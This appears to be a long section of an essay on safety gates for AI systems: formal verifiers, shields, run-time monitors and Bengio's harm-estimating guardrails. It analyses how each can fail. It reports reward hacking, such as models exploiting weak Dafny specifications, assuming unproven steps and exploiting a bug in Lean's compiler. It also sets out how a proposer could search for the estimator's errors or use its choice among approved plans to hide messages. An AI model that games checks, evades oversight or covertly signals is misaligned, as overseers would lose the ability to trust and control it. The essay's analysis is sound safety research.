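The verifier and the software around it can have errors too. In ordinary logic, anyone who can prove one false statement can prove every statement, so a single bug in a proof checker could let any plan through. Proposals for gates therefore call for a tiny checker.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, offer a good comparison between verified and unverified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs, and reported more than 325 new bugs after running it for three years. CompCert is a compiler with a formal proof that its translations are correct. According to a passage of the study quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith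 couldn't find a wrong translation, after about six years of processor time. Earlier testing had found some problems in CompCert, but the verified core did much better than any unverified compiler.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined the whole of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems for coordinating several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or caused wrong results, and some invalidated the verification itself.

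The bugs were all outside the verified core. Faria (2017), in a mailing-list post, quotes the paper's explanation that they were in the specifications, the "shim layer" that connects verified code to the rest of the computer, and auxiliary tools. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. Lecture notes from a course at MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list what is assumed to work correctly in such systems, including the operating system that sends their messages and the way engineers run the verifier.

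Even a correct proof of the whole program relies on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the machines' physical properties. A proof about a program assumes, for example, that memory keeps whatever the program writes to it. Computers also round most fractions, and Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof that treats rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the program that runs. Because 0.9 × 20 + 1 + 1 is exactly 20, the grid certificate passes with no margin, and even a tiny rounding error could matter.

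Ammann is more optimistic about software, and cites seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, and HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann thinks HACMS showed that formal methods can eliminate every exploitable bug. The 16 bugs suggest only that formal methods can eliminate nearly all the bugs in the part that the proof covers. Both projects also took a lot of expert labour, but Ammann expects AI to reduce the labour such work needs.

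This record is more encouraging about a gate's proof checker, which is small and does one well-defined job, than about the connections between the checker and everything else. A gate for a power grid has a much larger connection of this kind than IronFleet does, because its world model has to describe the grid. People found these bugs by reading code and running tests, and a capable proposer with a reason to look might find more.

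### Can a monitor catch the errors in time?

The usual remedy for model error is a run-time monitor with a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is an excellent idea, but that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

The objection works against anyone who presents the guarantee as unconditional, but the grid certificate is conditional. It guarantees that the flow stays in range if no disturbance is larger than 1, and the monitor checks whether that condition holds. The proof also shows operators which assumption to monitor. Without it, they would have to guess which of thousands of measurements mattered. Hatfield-Dodds is still right that the word "guaranteed" suggests more than this, and another commenter on Ammann's essay called it a misnomer for the same reason.

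How well a monitor works depends on how much margin the proposer has left. Suppose the flow is already 20 megawatts off schedule, the controller pushes it outward by 1, and a disturbance of 1.2 arrives. The deviation goes to 20.2. The monitor detects the bad assumption in the same minute that the flow leaves the safe range, which is too late to prevent the violation.

Lowering the gate's largest allowed adjustment from 1 to 0.9 fixes this by keeping the flow within 19 under the model. A disturbance of 2, twice what the model allows, would then raise the flow to at most 0.9 × 19 + 0.9 + 2 = 20. The monitor raises the alarm, and a backup controller that makes no adjustments keeps the flow at or below 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 from then on. This works only if the monitor responds within a minute and the rest of the equation is right.

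Some assumptions are much harder to monitor than a fixed limit. Suppose a fault's rate in the model is once in 10,000 minutes, but its true rate is once in 1,000. The fault has only about a 6% chance of occurring during an hour of monitoring. And a monitor can't detect an error in something nobody measures. If the model underestimates how hot a line gets and the line has no temperature sensor, the flow readings will look normal until the line fails.

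A search may also favour plans whose errors are hard to detect. Tian and colleagues tried to identify bad plans before carrying them out, using the predicted result and several measures of how unusual the predicted future looked. On the two-room task, these scores did little better than chance. The planner had selected plans whose predicted futures were convincing, so the bad plans looked as good as the rest. In Kieto's experiments, some policies went from winning about half of their real games to winning almost none. The decline showed up in the numbers of kills and deaths in real games, but not in any measurement taken inside the model.

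Tian and colleagues added a second source of information, a small network trained to infer the total action connecting two successive states. They penalised plans whose actions didn't match the network's inference, which raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76%. Nearly a quarter of the plans still failed, so this kind of check couldn't support a guarantee.

Singh also tested alarms that check whether a simulator's predictions are consistent with each other, for example whether the robot's joints move as fast as their predicted speeds imply. These alarms did no better than chance. ARIA's monitor would use a stronger test, comparing predictions with fresh measurements. Singh found that resetting the simulator to the robot's real state on a fixed schedule worked better than waiting for an alarm, which favours short approvals that begin with a new measurement.

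## What happens when AI systems train or search against a verifier?

The agents trained in learned simulators exploited models that nobody had designed to be sound. Experiments with *shields* come closer to testing a gatekeeper. A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, using a model meant to include at least every behavior the environment can produce. These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts toward the actions that have earned the most. The agent usually trains with the shield in place, so it has many chances to learn a way around the shield.

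### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training starts. Engineers supply a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a rough model of everything the environment might do next. The method turns these into a game in which the environment moves and the agent responds. It starts with all the safe states, then removes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to stay in the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. From any remaining state, the agent can stay safe forever. The shield blocks only actions that might lead out of this set.

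One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres of water. A valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and to limit wear, each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, another 6 litres could flow in before the valve could close, and the tank would be full. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

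A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that either way, the agent satisfies the specification as long as the abstraction is correct. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

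In tests on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and a water tank, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shielded agent broke neither of the two safety rules and performed the same as it did without the shield. Both kinds of agent found the best policy for the water tank, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

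So the shield restricted these searches without pushing them toward some other harm. But the conditions were favourable, because the abstractions of the grid worlds were exact and the rules covered everything that counted as harm in them.

### Does the agent learn to rely on the shield?

When a shield replaces an action, the designers can penalise the agent's original choice or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With credit, an unsafe choice can become part of the agent's best policy, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Penalties don't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe choices either. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. They reason from the learning rules and report no test with the shield removed, so it isn't clear how badly the agents would have behaved without it.

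Discouraging this reliance can reduce performance. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agents that found the best path were those that could submit a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. The shield took the first safe action on the list. Agents that were penalized, or could submit only one action, found worse paths.

Engineers can also add a shield to a policy after training. Such a policy hasn't learned to rely on the shield or to operate at the limits of what the shield allows, but the shield may put the policy in situations it never trained for. A gate could likewise be used during training or added afterward. ARIA's design allows training against the gate, since developers may feed the verifier's counterexamples back to the proposer.

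A policy's reliance on the shield matters most when the model of the environment is wrong. In the game that defines the shield, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. From then on, the shield permits every action. A policy that had relied on the shield throughout training would have no protection in a situation that nobody had modelled. This is a good reason to combine a gate with a monitor and a backup controller, as ARIA plans to.

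### Spending a risk budget

Some tasks can't be made completely safe, so a shield that blocked every risky action would leave the agent nothing to do. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) instead limit the agent's risk, for example to a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. For each state, a program first computes a close upper bound on the lowest risk any policy could achieve from there. Each time the agent acts, it divides the allowed risk among the states that might come next.

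Suppose the budget is 1% and an action has two equally likely outcomes. The agent could assign a budget of 1% to each outcome, or 0.2% to one and 1.8% to the other. The shield requires the average to be at most 1% and each outcome's budget to be at least the bound computed for the resulting state.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the agent can learn under these rules stays within the budget, both during and after training. If the computed bounds are exact, the rules also still allow the best policy that stays within the budget. In six simulated environments, with limits from 0.1% to 5%, the shielded agents stayed safe throughout. In four of the grid worlds, they finished with nearly the maximum reward.

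Two of these grid worlds had lava near the direct route to the goal, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a random direction. The unshielded agent learned almost at once to head straight for the goal. The shielded agent took much longer, but it earned almost the full reward by finding a bridge in one world and a way around the lava in the other. In this case the shield redirected the search, but toward the kind of plan people wanted.

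The two theorems give an agent no incentive to stay well inside its limit. If taking risks brings more reward, the best policy may use the entire budget. In one task, an agent chose between fast and slow refills to keep a media stream from running out of data. The probability of using the fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps could be at most 0.1%. Fast refills help the score, so an agent maximizing it has good reason to go right up to 20. The simulated aircraft in Mehmood and colleagues' experiments similarly ended up near their limit.

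This method requires engineers to know in advance all the environment's behavior that affects safety. Newer methods try to learn this instead. In *ProSh* (2025), the guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from probabilities that it estimates while the agent explores, so the agent has to take some risks in order to estimate them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. On navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer with no loss of task performance. But an agent may be able to exploit errors in a learned shield, as it can in a learned world model.

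### Rewarding a language model for passing a verifier

A language model that writes programs has far more options than a robot with four moves in a grid world, so it is a harder test for any check. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns its reward without doing the intended task.

In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. The model earned 1 point for a program that passed the verifier and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed. It earned nothing if it changed the specification or switched off verification. During a run of about 200,000 verifier calls, its average score on tasks held out from training rose from 0.022 to a best of 0.581.

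Tan then examined the model's answers to five of these tasks and found two main ways it was scoring without solving the problem. Some specifications were too weak. For example, a task about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program always returned zero. Other specifications contained a function that computed the answer, so the model only had to call it. The model's answers to the five tasks also became short and repetitive as training went on. The verifier was correct to accept these programs, because they met their specifications.

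Tan had another AI rate a larger collection of tasks, and kept those with reasonably faithful specifications that didn't reveal too much and weren't too easy. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed. When Tan repeated the training on the filtered collection, the score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were also harder and used a different answer format, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure hacking, but it does suggest that weak specifications had contributed a lot to the first result.

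*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an audit that takes precedence over the verifier. The audit checks that the model hasn't altered the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. A program that passes the verifier but fails the audit scores less than an honest, unfinished attempt. In one episode, the model worked out that the task was impossible and assumed the missing step. The verifier accepted the result, but the audit caught the assumption.

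They also give partial credit for each completed part of a proof, which can create new ways to score points with little effort. So they fix the list of things to prove before the model starts and give the most weight to the program's main purpose. They tested one part of the scoring with deliberately empty proofs, which passed most of the checks in the obvious design. A redesign cut that pass rate by about two thirds.

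With a 35-billion-parameter model, the share of held-out tasks that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. On SWE-Proof, which uses real problems from Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. Some of the successes on DafnyBench may be less impressive than they look, since Tan's filter rejected about a third of its tasks.

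A proof about a separate formal program doesn't show that the model can fix the original problem. Ma and colleagues therefore also asked the model to repair the project's own code, and they graded the repair with tests the model couldn't see.

| Held-out SWE-Proof tasks | Before training | Best after training |
|---|---|---|
| Formal program passed the verifier and the audit | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Repair passed the hidden tests | 59.6% | 72.5% |
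| Difference | 16.5 points | 15.6 points |

If training had mainly taught the model to satisfy the verifier, the difference should have grown. It hardly changed, so in this case the model seems to have learned the intended skill as well as how to write the proofs. But the training also rewarded repairs that passed the hidden tests, which probably helped. The difference is also an imperfect measure of hacking, because a model can prove its formal program correct without exploiting the verifier and still make a mistake in the repair.

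### Are proofs harder to cheat than tests?

In November 2025, Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that feedback from a trusted proof kernel (a small proof checker) is "much harder for an AI system to 'reward hack'" than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover all cases, while tests cover only some. The claim matters in practice because ARIA wants frontier AI companies to train their models with its tools.

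Tests do let many wrong programs through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the original HumanEval tests with a much larger set. Among programs that were wrong according to the larger set, the share that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass. Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o are old, but this pattern was very consistent across 17 models.

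A proof rules out this kind of error, because a program that fails on any input can't be proved correct for all of them. But the model in Tan's thesis succeeded without making such an error. Its cowbell program met the specification for every possible input, yet it would probably have failed an ordinary test with a known answer. Dalrymple's reason is therefore sound for this kind of error, but proving the wrong property for every input doesn't help. Proofs and tests can catch different mistakes, so it makes sense to use both when people can work out some of the right answers in advance.

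The studies used different tasks and models, so we can't use their percentages to measure how much proofs reduce hacking. The reduction probably also depends on who writes the statement to be proved. *TLA-Prover* (2026) points out that in a proof assistant such as Lean, even a shortcut proof needs a nontrivial goal. If a model writes both a design and the property to check, it can pass by choosing a property that is always true. The proposer in ARIA's design can't do this because it can't edit the specification.

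The checking software can also be flawed. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), researchers reported in 2025 that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a flaw in Lean's compiler, which let some invalid proofs compile. The paper's title calls for auditing proofs at the kernel level, which fits Dalrymple's emphasis on a *trusted* kernel. Successful compilation is weaker evidence than a kernel's approval of the finished proof, so rewarding a model for proofs that compile trains it against the weaker check.

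### Sampling until something passes

An AI can benefit from a checker's errors without training, by trying again until something passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each of several models, used the original unit tests as the checker, and used a larger set to judge the programs that passed.

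Extra attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, no amount of sampling will raise its accuracy above 80%. Several models couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm from submitting a wrong program. When this was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free. If the harm is great enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

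Wrong submissions also became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so the later attempts go to hard tasks, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the chance that it submits a correct answer is

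(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. The table compares a task the model solves on 1 attempt in 10 with one it solves on 1 attempt in 1,000.

| Attempts | Easier task: submits a correct answer | Easier task: submits a wrong answer | Harder task: submits a correct answer | Harder task: submits a wrong answer |
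|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 61% | 11% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 85% | 15% | 4% | 84% |

If a checker passes 1 bad answer in 50, the answer it ends up approving on the harder task is bad 84% of the time. Unlike the earlier calculation for best-of-N, this one involves no maximizer. The system tries answers until one passes, without favoring bad ones.

Using several checkers doesn't reliably solve this, because their mistakes often coincide. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, wrong answers fooled the judges less consistently, and using nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a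 quarter.

Iyengar also tested a system that submits whichever answer receives the highest score from a combination of AI checkers. It was right 86% to 93% of the time on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single judge. The system's performance depends on how reliable the very highest scores are, as with the maximizers that Taylor analysed.

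The two studies' findings are compatible, although they seem to disagree about which models are more dangerous. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weaker model's *accepted* programs are more often wrong, while Iyengar found that a stronger model's *wrong* programs are more often accepted. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model is safer overall because it makes fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

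### Which results apply to a sound checker?

If "wrong" means violating the specification according to the world model, a sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so f is zero and the limit on repeated sampling disappears. With 100 attempts at the harder task above, the checker would accept a correct answer 9.5% of the time and would never accept a wrong one. This is why Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers separately from unit tests.

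If "wrong" means harmful, a specification gap or a model gap can raise f above zero again, and the formula and the table then apply to a sound gate as well. Iyengar's results also suggest that f may depend on the proposer. Engineers would then have to remeasure a gate's false acceptances for each new proposer, and they might find that a larger share of the harmful plans get through. When Iyengar studied AI scorers instead of tests, adjusting the pass mark for each model removed this effect. A gate that checks proofs has no pass mark to adjust, because a proof is either valid or invalid.

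The finding about judges that make the same mistakes applies only in part. A second proof checker protects against bugs in the first, but both would accept a harmful plan that satisfies the specification. A second specification written by different people could rule out that plan if they thought of something the first group missed.

The results of Alshiekh, Hamel-De le Court and their colleagues apply most directly, because their shields are sound relative to a model and the agents were optimizing for reward. The main doubt is whether these shields would work on much larger problems. The largest environment, a version of Pac-Man, had a little over 100,000 states that mattered for safety, and the only harm was being caught by a ghost. A national grid has far more states and many more kinds of harm. Shields that learn estimates of risk could handle larger problems, but they are not sound.

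Tan's result applies in full, since the model exploited weak specifications even though the verifier worked correctly. The result may understate the problem for a gate, because a model with 7 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. But the model had also trained on hundreds of tasks with weak specifications. A proposer trained on well-specified tasks might not learn to exploit gaps, though if it is a maximizer, it could still find them by searching. If frontier companies train their models on ARIA's tools, the quality of the specifications in those training tasks could matter almost as much as that of the specifications in the gate.

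## Can an estimate of harm serve as the gate when no proof can be found?

A sound checker never accepts a plan that is unsafe in its model, but useful proofs may be impossible to find for many plans. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI, proposes a gate based on estimated harm for these cases. An AI system that learns to explain and predict the world, without pursuing goals of its own, estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The gate blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

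### Which theory should the gate believe?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when such an estimate can be trusted. Their system considers many theories of how the world works, because nobody knows which is true. Given data D, it assigns each theory τ a weight, called its posterior probability:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(τ) is the prior, the theory's weight before any data arrive. P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if the theory is true, so theories that predict the data well gain weight.

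Suppose three theories of a power grid remain, and they disagree about whether a schedule would cause a blackout.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a blackout if the theory is true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |

The weighted average is about 0.5%, so the schedule passes a 1% threshold even though the real risk is 40% if C is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote may go against that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk is never lower than the correct one. A gate that uses the highest estimate still needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to include.

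Their first rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, and uses that chance as the estimate. Here it picks C and rejects the schedule. They prove that after enough data, this estimate is never below the true risk, because the true theory then has the largest weight and another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. It doesn't give the amount of data needed.

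The independence assumption fails when an agent learns as it acts, so the gate needs a second rule. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.005, the gate keeps theory C and rejects the schedule, but with α = 0.05 it drops C and the estimate falls to 0.2%.

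If α is less than δ × P(τ\*), where τ\* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low for any action. This guarantee is strong, but it requires a very small α. Bengio's later work uses a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word, starts with a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For 99% confidence, α would have to be below about 10⁻³², so the gate would have to account for theories with almost no support. A realistic theory of a power grid would be far longer than 100 bits and would require an even smaller α.

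### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a ten-armed bandit, a simulated slot machine. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features produce reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists serves as a theory. The agent favours arms with high expected reward, which conflicts with safety because the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit set at roughly the best arm's average reward. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and ends early if the machine explodes or the gate rejects every arm.

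They ran 10,000 episodes for each gate, with several thresholds for the estimated chance of an explosion.

| How the gate estimates risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, which a real gate wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Weighted average of the theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Second rule, α near 0 | Few explosions, but little reward because it rejects almost every arm |
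| Second rule, middling α | Roughly like the weighted average |
| Second rule, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so explosions are frequent |
| First rule | About as conservative as the second rule with α near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't help if the threshold is too high, since a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% risk of an explosion. The guarantee is also weak at the more useful settings of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001.

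When α was large, the second rule overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low. The average rate of overestimation can therefore hide underestimates for the actions that are most important to block.

### From the oracle to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents a broader design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and a neural network uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. As a guardrail, the system estimates whether a question, answer or action would lead to harm.

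Harm can be defined in ordinary language, because the system can treat different readings of the definition like different theories. If a rule protects "essential" electricity supplies, one plausible reading covers a hospital's heating, and the gate can reject a plan that is dangerous only under that reading. This could close some specification gaps, but it doesn't help with a harm that no reading of the rule includes.

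*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimator, which it calls the Predictor, in more detail. The Predictor's training data separate verified facts from claims. A sentence on a website becomes "this person wrote this sentence", and the Predictor has to infer whether the sentence is true. This is meant to let it explain human writing without imitating human goals. The paper states requirements for this conversion but does not yet give an algorithm that meets them.

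The guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm H if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ t

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, t is the threshold, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

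When risk is measured in odds, a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts about the same as a rise from 30% to 46%. Small increases can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk from each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the total, and suggest a risk budget as one solution.

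The paper's main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a Predictor whose guarded answers cause too much harm:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Neither can be calculated directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small. In their example, seriously harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If each error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, since real errors may well be correlated.

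LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions. One experiment on LawZero's research page is about a related danger, that a model might notice when it is in training. Open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify which sentence researchers had disturbed inside the network, but this doesn't test the guardrail. In late July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

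The immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In the 2025 design, an early version would be a fine-tuned frontier model. It would lack much of the protection the theory describes, because frontier models have already learned from human writing and from rewards for their answers.

### Why a search finds the underestimates

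Suppose a proposer can generate 1,000 profitable plans, each with a true 2% chance of causing harm, and the gate's limit is 0.5%. The estimated risk is 2% for 980 plans, 3.9% for ten, and 0.1% for the remaining ten. The average estimate is correct, and the gate correctly rejects 99% of the plans. But the ten that pass are 20 times as risky as estimated. If an operator ran 100 plans like these, the estimates would imply a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful outcome, but the real chance would be 87%.

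A single random proposal would probably fail this test. A proposer that keeps trying until something passes is certain to end up with an underestimate, even without any information about the estimator's errors. With a sound upper bound, a plan with a 2% risk could never receive a bound of 0.1%, however long the proposer searched. Selection therefore matters much more when the gate uses an estimate than when it requires a sound proof.

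The 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure in the chatbot example assumes that all the errors line up by chance. Suppose instead that the estimator wrongly passes 1% of harmful replies, independently, and a hostile chatbot can try 2,000 such replies at every turn. The chance that all 2,000 are blocked on at least one of 10,000 turns is about 1 in 50,000. The estimator's errors don't need to be coordinated, because the chatbot can search for them at each turn. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers goals that arise inside the Predictor and leaves out hostile queries and agents built around it. But a guardrail for other companies' agents would be exposed to this kind of search.

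Some guardrails help the agent find an action they will allow. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, the guardrail explains why it blocked an action, and the agent then proposes another. The explanation helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it could also help a dishonest one find wording that passes.

An exact Bayesian average would be less vulnerable. If its prior were right and the proposer knew nothing that the estimator didn't, searching for a low estimate wouldn't make that estimate misleading. But a proposer that knew theory C was true could pick plans that are harmful only under C. This is one reason for the 2025 paper's requirement that the guardrail be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Even then, the proposer might have information that the guardrail lacks.

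### Rejecting a plan if any plausible theory predicts harm

The second rule from 2024 handles selection better because its guarantee covers every action at once. If the true theory is among those the gate keeps, no amount of searching by the proposer will find an action whose risk the gate underestimates. The set of theories then serves the same purpose as an overapproximating world model.

The rule may also help against tampering. Suppose one theory bases harm on what actually happens, and another bases it on what the sensors record. The two agree as long as the sensors work, so ordinary data can't distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both theories in consideration, and if tampering counts as harm under the one based on actual events, the gate can block the first attempt.

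All this requires the gate to find the right theories and calculate their predictions correctly. In practice, neural networks would approximate both steps. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter and no way to know whether any are missing. It also warns that a search can find "false treasures" in an overconfident model, as happened with the learned simulators. According to the 2026 paper's accuracy result, confident mistakes become rare among the queries the Predictor normally receives, but a proposer can seek out the queries that produce them. Bengio and colleagues listed the problem as open in 2024, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

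A cautious gate also rejects good plans. Suppose each mistaken theory wrongly predicts harm from a random tenth of them. With 20 such theories, only 12% of good plans pass, and with 50, only 0.5%. The gate would probably reject new kinds of plan most often, because existing data can't refute a theory that predicts harm from something nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, but that helps least with plans no person would think of. The bandit experiment shows a clear trade-off between safety and usefulness when a cautious gate filters an agent's actions. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be true of the Predictor by itself.

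### Can prediction be kept apart from decision-making?

LawZero's proposal depends on a system, the Predictor, that predicts very well without pursuing goals. The main method is *consequence-invariance*: training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then throws the game to make the prediction come true. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so training gives it no reward for influencing events to match its predictions.

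This is a plausible way to separate prediction from choice within the Predictor, though a hidden goal could still arise by accident. The separation is valuable for a gate because an estimator without goals has none that helping a dangerous proposer would serve. But *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an AI that can only answer questions affects the world through its answers. When several predictions would each come true if released, the 2026 design leaves the choice among them to the *scaffold*, the ordinary code around the Predictor, which must use explicit rules that people can audit.

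The separation ends when the scaffold starts searching over predictions. Someone could use the Predictor to estimate the cost of a million grid schedules and write a short program that runs the cheapest one. The whole system would then be a maximizer, even though the Predictor itself would still have no goals. The 2025 paper similarly warns that repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it turns the predictor into an agent.

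When the Predictor serves as a gate, the proposer optimizes over actions and can search as hard as before. Training also optimizes the Predictor's fit to the data, and the cautious rule searches for alarming theories, but neither picks the plan. A powerful proposer therefore puts the guardrail's definition of harm under optimization pressure, which makes that definition matter more for a guardrail than Bengio and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper. They say that defining harm well enough to withstand such pressure would arguably solve alignment by itself, but that their own definition doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis.

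## Can the proposer's choice among approved plans be limited?

More than one plan will usually pass a gate, whether the gate relies on proofs or on estimates of harm, and the proposer decides which of them to submit. Picking one of N approved plans can convey up to log₂ N bits. For a million approved plans, that limit is about 20 bits, enough to encode any six-digit number.

The proposer could use those bits to send a message to someone who knows the code, or to pick whichever plan best serves its own purpose. In the earlier grid example, 10 of the 100,000 approved plans are harmful, so a random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. Each bit of choice can at most double that chance, so 13.3 bits are enough to make harm certain, and a free choice among 100,000 plans provides 16.6 bits.

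### Proving that only one plan is acceptable

If a proof showed that only one plan is acceptable, the proposer would be left with the single bit described in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals adopted this idea, with certificates of the "correctness and uniqueness of the solution".

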